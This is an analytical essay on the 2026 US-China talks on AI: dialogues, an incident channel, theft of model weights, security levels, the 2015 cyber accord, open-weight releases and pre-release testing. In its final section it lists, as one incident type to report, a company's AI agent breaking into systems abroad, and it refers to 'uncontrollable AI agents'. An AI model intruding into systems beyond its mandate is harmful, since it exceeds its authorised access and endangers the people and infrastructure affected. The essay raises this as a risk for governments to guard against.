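Keeping powerful models from third parties could mean several things. Better security at the developer helps prevent a criminal group from stealing a model's weights, stricter checks on customers help prevent it from opening an account under a false name, and limits on publication help prevent it from downloading a model the developer has released. Bessent did not say which he meant. He said that China wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead, and that Washington would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values"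 into the models and take them to the world, a description Beijing was unlikely to accept.

The written statements contain much less detail. The American fact sheet on the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, beef, poultry and rare earths but does not mention AI. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that the two presidents had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He mentioned neither a protocol nor non-state actors. In May both governments confirmed only that they would hold talks on AI.

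### What followed by December

Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, who also lead the trade negotiations, met for 12 hours in New York on 20 September. Bessent announced afterward that the two sides had "formalized something called the USA-China AI Dialogues" and that they wanted a line for reporting incidents. According to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*, he said the next step was shared protocols on uncontrollable AI agents and on cyber and biological weapons in the hands of non-state actors. So the protocol he had announced in May did not yet exist in September.

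| Meeting | What American officials announced | What Chinese officials confirmed | Written text on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from the most powerful models | An agreement to hold government talks | Nothing in the American fact sheet |
| New York and Washington, September | A regular dialogue, and a communication channel for AI incidents | A first dialogue, held as part of the trade consultations | A few sentences in the American fact sheet |
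| Shenzhen, November | An understanding that humans will be involved in military decisions that use AI | Xi's call for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for permanent human control | Nothing on the military understanding |

China's commerce ministry confirmed the September dialogue at a press briefing, the business news outlet Yicai (2026) reported. The American account is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to the passage quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries "established" a dialogue on risks and benefits and "agreed to establish" the channel. The fact sheet uses "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence".

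*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a commentary from the American Institute for Security and Technology, noted that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, and there is no sign that anyone signed anything on AI. Some press reports overstated the outcome. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, called it a "pact", and Qazinform wrote of a formal framework on security risks. Berkowitz also wrote that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what the two sides would tell each other. In mid-November the channel was still not operating, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), and officials relied on direct contact between senior people.

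The presidents' meeting in Shenzhen added little in writing. Before the trip, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Afterwards he said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (quoted in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government put that understanding in a written statement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). The Chinese account gives Xi's more general wish that AI should always remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

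The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026) reported that the next dialogue would take place on 27 November. Public reports do not make clear whether it did. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Neither government refers in its published passages on AI to model weights or to the security of the companies that hold them. The United States did address theft that month, but with other partners. On 15 November the State Department announced a declaration on AI supply chains with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The ten countries promise to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology, which they define broadly enough to include software and knowledge. A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, responded that China opposed closed and exclusive groupings.

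### How much to ask of the talks

MacCarthy and Schonander want modest talks in which technical experts from both governments regularly exchange what they know about a short list of dangers, such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and AI failures in critical infrastructure. The governments would not trade concessions. Instead, MacCarthy and Schonander favor what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" action, in which each country adopts a safeguard because it finds it useful. They cite the Lima statement, for which the two governments negotiated the timing of the announcement but each had its own reasons for the policy. Limits on releasing models could come later, once trust has recovered a little.

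MacCarthy and Schonander quote a more ambitious proposal from the analyst Paul Triolo for a "crisis management mechanism", in which the governments would define red lines around AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation, model theft and use by third parties. It is the only one of these proposals that explicitly covers model theft. The governments have good reason to agree on such lines before a crisis, since officials who discover a theft will have no time to work out what the other side regards as an act of aggression. But Washington already accuses Chinese companies of copying American models by distillation, and Beijing denies it, so a red line on model theft would quickly turn into an argument about whether China had crossed it.

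Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would constrain China's development of AI and place "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". He would also tighten export controls to keep the American lead as large as possible, and would leave those controls out of the safety talks. His position is consistent from the American side, because small limits would not erase a large lead. But China would have to accept limits while the United States further restricted China's chip supply, and it is hard to see why it would agree unless it strongly feared AI itself.

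Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the American security consultancy Gladstone AI, are more pessimistic. Their *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) reports that the arms control negotiators they consulted expected no treaty with China. This testimony is second-hand and concerns treaties, so it is weak evidence against an exchange of warnings or test methods. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings gives reasons for the same doubt in *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays by American and Chinese scholars who meet regularly to discuss AI and security. He argues that laboratories and computers lack the large, distinctive sites that made missiles countable, and that governments have never agreed on how to verify the ban on biological weapons.

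Trump has ruled out much of this, saying in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

Chinese officials speak in general terms about cooperation and human control, but Chinese scholars are more specific. Qi Haotian, a Chinese contributor to the Brookings essays, calls preventing AI-enabled harm by non-state actors a matter of shared national security. He wants small, separate steps on particular dangers and warns against broad limits on the spread of AI capabilities, which could hold back poorer countries. Zheng Lefeng, another contributor, thinks the subject is easier than military or economic matters because neither country would have to restrain its own AI development. He also expects that an agreement between the two countries would not be enough, because criminals would move to whichever country regulates least.

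According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington had asked for the talks because it feared losing its advantage after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. Bessent had said that Beijing wanted the talks because China was behind. Each government can tell its public that the other needed the talks more, which probably makes it easier to continue them.

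### Each is the other's main suspect

American developers have more reason to fear China than any other state, and China also has reason to suspect the United States. In 2014 *The New York Times* and *Der Spiegel* reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the National Security Agency had broken into the servers of the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei.

Such suspicion rules out sharing the details of defenses, but not cooperation against criminals. Kyle Chan points out in the Brookings essays that the two countries have cooperated to a limited degree on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that joint work on drugs and online fraud had brought results. Police forces can do this while their countries continue to spy on each other. According to Bessent, nobody at the two presidents' meeting raised the espionage allegations about a Chinese woman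 close to Jensen Huang, the former head of the chipmaker Nvidia. China has called those allegations groundless.

Because they distrust each other, the two governments may not agree on who counts as a "non-state actor". i-Soon, a private Shanghai company whose files were leaked in 2024, sold hacking services to Chinese police and intelligence agencies. If such a contractor stole a model, Washington would call it a state operation and Beijing could call it a crime by a private firm. The September advisory on distillation raised the same problem, because the American agencies alleged government awareness but not direction. A protocol would work best on groups that both governments already prosecute.

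### Who loses more from better locks

As long as American models are better, China has more to gain from stealing them than the United States has from stealing Chinese ones, so China would lose more from protection that stops state attackers. Theft by criminals and terrorists hurts both countries. In a hypothetical example, SL3 security everywhere would spare each country 3 units of harm from such theft, and SL5 would spare each 4. SL5 would also end theft by states, which is worth 4 units to China and 1 to the United States, each at the other's expense.

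| Both countries' developers adopt | Effect on the United States | Effect on China |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | +3 | +3 |
| SL5 | +7 | +1 |
| SL5, if stealing American models is worth 6 | +9 | −1 |

In the second row, China is better off than without an agreement, but it might still refuse because the United States gains seven times as much. Political scientists call this the problem of relative gains, in which rivals care about who ends up ahead as well as about their own improvement. In the third row, China is worse off than without an agreement. Only SL3, which leaves spying largely untouched, benefits both sides equally.

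The seriousness of the obstacle depends on how much a stolen model is worth. American estimates of the US lead in 2026 range from four months to a year, so a theft would save China roughly that much time. Chinese companies already close part of the gap through distillation and their own research, and a shortage of advanced chips limits how many copies of a stolen model they could run. A stolen model would be worth even less if China caught up, and Chinese developers would then have as much to lose from theft as American ones. It would be worth more if models began to do most AI research themselves, since a lead of a few months might then decide the race. An agreement on SL4 or SL5 is therefore most plausible once the two countries' models are about equally capable, but they could agree on SL3 before then.

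The Americans would lose something too, because SL5 in China would hide Chinese projects from American intelligence.

### Spying is not against international law

A treaty against stealing weights would also depart from existing practice, because no general rule of international law forbids one state to spy on another in peacetime. Nearly all countries send spies abroad, and they punish the spies they catch under their own criminal law. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study by international lawyers of how existing law applies to cyber operations, reaches the same conclusion about cyber espionage, though the method used may be illegal, for instance if it causes physical damage.

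The American government has relied on this freedom. In 2015 it discovered that hackers had taken the personnel records of more than 21 million people, including the background checks of officials with access to secrets. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, named China as the leading suspect and said, with grudging respect, that the United States would not have hesitated given the same chance.

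The legal gap need not prevent an agreement, because states can promise each other not to do things that are lawful. It is harder to find a promise that both sides want to make. In 2015 the two governments found one by distinguishing between types of espionage by their purpose.

### The accord of 2015

On 25 September 2015, Presidents Xi Jinping and Barack Obama announced at the White House that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" intended to give its companies a commercial advantage. The promise did not cover spying for national security. The two governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime, set up a twice-yearly ministerial dialogue, and open a hotline for urgent cases. They signed no treaty and provided for no inspections or penalties. China made a similar promise to Britain the next month,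 and G20 leaders endorsed the principle in November.

The best-known measurement comes from *Red Line Drawn* (2016), in which the American security company FireEye counted intrusions by 72 groups it suspected of working from China. The number it detected fell from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten a month by the spring of 2016. Most of the drop came before the accord, and FireEye dated the start of the decline to the middle of 2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi spoke. Another firm, CrowdStrike, reported that Chinese-linked hackers tried to break into seven American technology and pharmaceutical companies within three weeks of the announcement, starting the day after it.

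Several other things could explain the decline.

- In May 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies, and in August 2015 American officials let it be known that they were preparing sanctions.
- Xi was reorganizing the armed forces and pursuing corruption, which would have hampered officers who sold stolen data privately.
- Responsibility for much of the hacking seems to have moved from the military to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were harder to detect. Some of the apparent decline may therefore be a decline in what FireEye could see.

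The threat of sanctions probably mattered more than the accord's wording, which is an argument for pressure. The accord still had value because Xi needed a way to respond without appearing to surrender, and Washington needed to define what should stop.

The restraint did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior National Security Agency official, said that China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The next month American prosecutors charged two men with stealing data from more than 45 technology companies in a campaign linked to China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the charges. The threat that had helped produce the agreement had by then lost much of its force, because the two countries were in a trade war and Washington was already imposing tariffs.

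Even two years of restraint would be valuable for AI, because a stolen model is probably outdated within one. But the comparison with the 2015 promise fails in two ways. First, a fall from 60 intrusions a month to ten greatly helps industry as a whole but does little for a developer with one set of weights to lose, because a single successful theft is enough. Second, the 2015 promise was possible because commercial espionage could be separated from security espionage, and that line hardly exists for a frontier model. The same model can serve as an office assistant or help a military hacker find security flaws, so an intelligence service that stole it could plausibly claim that it needed to know what the other side's weapons could do.

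A promise about AI would need a different limit. Each government could, for example, promise not to pass models it steals from other countries to companies, contractors or armed groups. This would not restrict espionage, but it would address the danger that both governments say they fear. Compliance would be nearly impossible to verify, but the two governments made the 2015 promise despite the same problem.

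### Published weights

China's leading developers publish the weights of most of their models, so a rule on guarding weights would bind them only until publication, as the Seoul commitments do. If anyone can download a capable model a few months later, such a rule only delays criminals' access to it.

The delay is still useful. Suppose an American model can find flaws in hospital software in January, and an open-weight model matches it in September. If nobody steals the American model, hospitals have eight months to repair their systems before criminals can use the open one to find the same flaws. Securing the best closed model gives defenders until the best open model catches up, and they have to use that time to make repairs.

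The United States cannot easily ask China to stop releasing open models. MacCarthy and Schonander expect that Beijing would see such pressure as an attempt to hold back its AI industry, since Chinese companies use open models to win users at home and abroad. Qi's warning about limits on the spread of AI also suggests that Beijing would object. The US government also encourages open models and restricts none of them, and its 2025 AI Action Plan praises their "geostrategic value". Bessent, however, speaks of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use.

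Testing before release is a more promising subject for the talks than security because it applies both to developers that publish their models and to those that sell them. Gilad Abiri (2026), in a column for the Chinese business magazine *Caixin*, argues that the two governments should next discuss what a developer has to do before it releases a system. A test for help with biological weapons is useful for both kinds of model, but it is more urgent for a published one, since the developer cannot withdraw it. A Chinese company that found such an ability could remove it or keep the model closed, and a rule on guarding weights would have something to protect only if the company kept the model closed.

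This obstacle may also shrink by itself. If Chinese models become capable enough to threaten China's banks and power grid, Beijing will have its own reason to stop their publication. But neither government has set a threshold at which a model would be too dangerous to publish.

### Nobody who can both promise and check

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written by an American research center on China, describes an "expertise-authority gap" in Washington and Beijing. The officials who understand frontier models have little power, and those with power cannot evaluate a model.

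Most of Washington's expertise is at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models under voluntary arrangements with developers and cannot forbid a release. Its position is insecure. The White House removed a new director in April after four days, and in June officials reportedly told the center to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. The Treasury leads the talks with a small staff and no tradition of AI work. In Beijing, at least eight ministries, agencies and military bodies have a stake in the subject, and no evaluator has clear authority.

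The same problem hurt the Geneva talks, though accounts of it differ. MacCarthy and Schonander describe American technical experts facing Chinese diplomats who turned the discussion to politics and trade. The Asia Society analysis attributes the problem to a lack of technical capacity and authority on both sides, and notes that the American delegation came from the White House and State Department.

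Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai observe that running the dialogue through the trade teams has partly solved the problem of access, because these teams meet often and their leaders can reach the presidents. They also expect the talks to lean toward trade and export controls, which MacCarthy, Schonander and McGuire all want to avoid. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. An AI dialogue inside a trade negotiation could also be suspended over a tariff dispute.

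Governments can make promises without a dedicated agency, as Obama and Xi did, and a president can instruct several departments at once. But the lack of an agency does prevent some promises from being kept. The American government could not now commit its AI companies to SL3, because no federal law requires them to meet any security level. China's government could probably order its companies to comply, but would have trouble proving that they had.

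### What each could do without trusting the other

Each government could start by requiring SL3 of its own frontier developers, whether or not the other does. Each has a domestic reason to do so, because criminals who steal an American model will attack hospitals in the United States as well as elsewhere, and the same goes for China. The United States could write the requirement into federal contracts until Congress passes a law. China already makes companies register generative AI services before offering them to the public, and could add security to the conditions for registration.

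Each country could test its own developers' most capable models before release, including those the developers intend to publish, to see whether they could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The biological tests would be easier to discuss afterwards than the cyber tests. According to Asia Society's analysis, chemical, biological and nuclear dangers are the most tractable early subject, and cyber operations are the most sensitive, given American complaints about Chinese hacking. The two sides could compare methods without exchanging models or results.

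Both governments could announce now what they would report over the incident channel. Three kinds of incident would be enough: a frontier model's weights have leaked to a criminal group, a group has offered a stolen model for sale, or a company's AI agent has broken into systems in the other country. The government receiving a warning would not have to take it on trust, because its own agencies could look for the sale or check the system. But the channel has to be working before an incident, and somebody has to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Washington and Moscow have kept their hotline in working order by exchanging test messages every hour.

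Each government could also make stolen models harder to use within its borders by requiring data centers to check who rents large numbers of chips and by prosecuting people who sell stolen weights, wherever the weights came from. Each could order its intelligence services to guard any foreign model they obtain at least as strictly as their own secrets and to keep it from contractors. Neither would have to admit having such a model to give this order.
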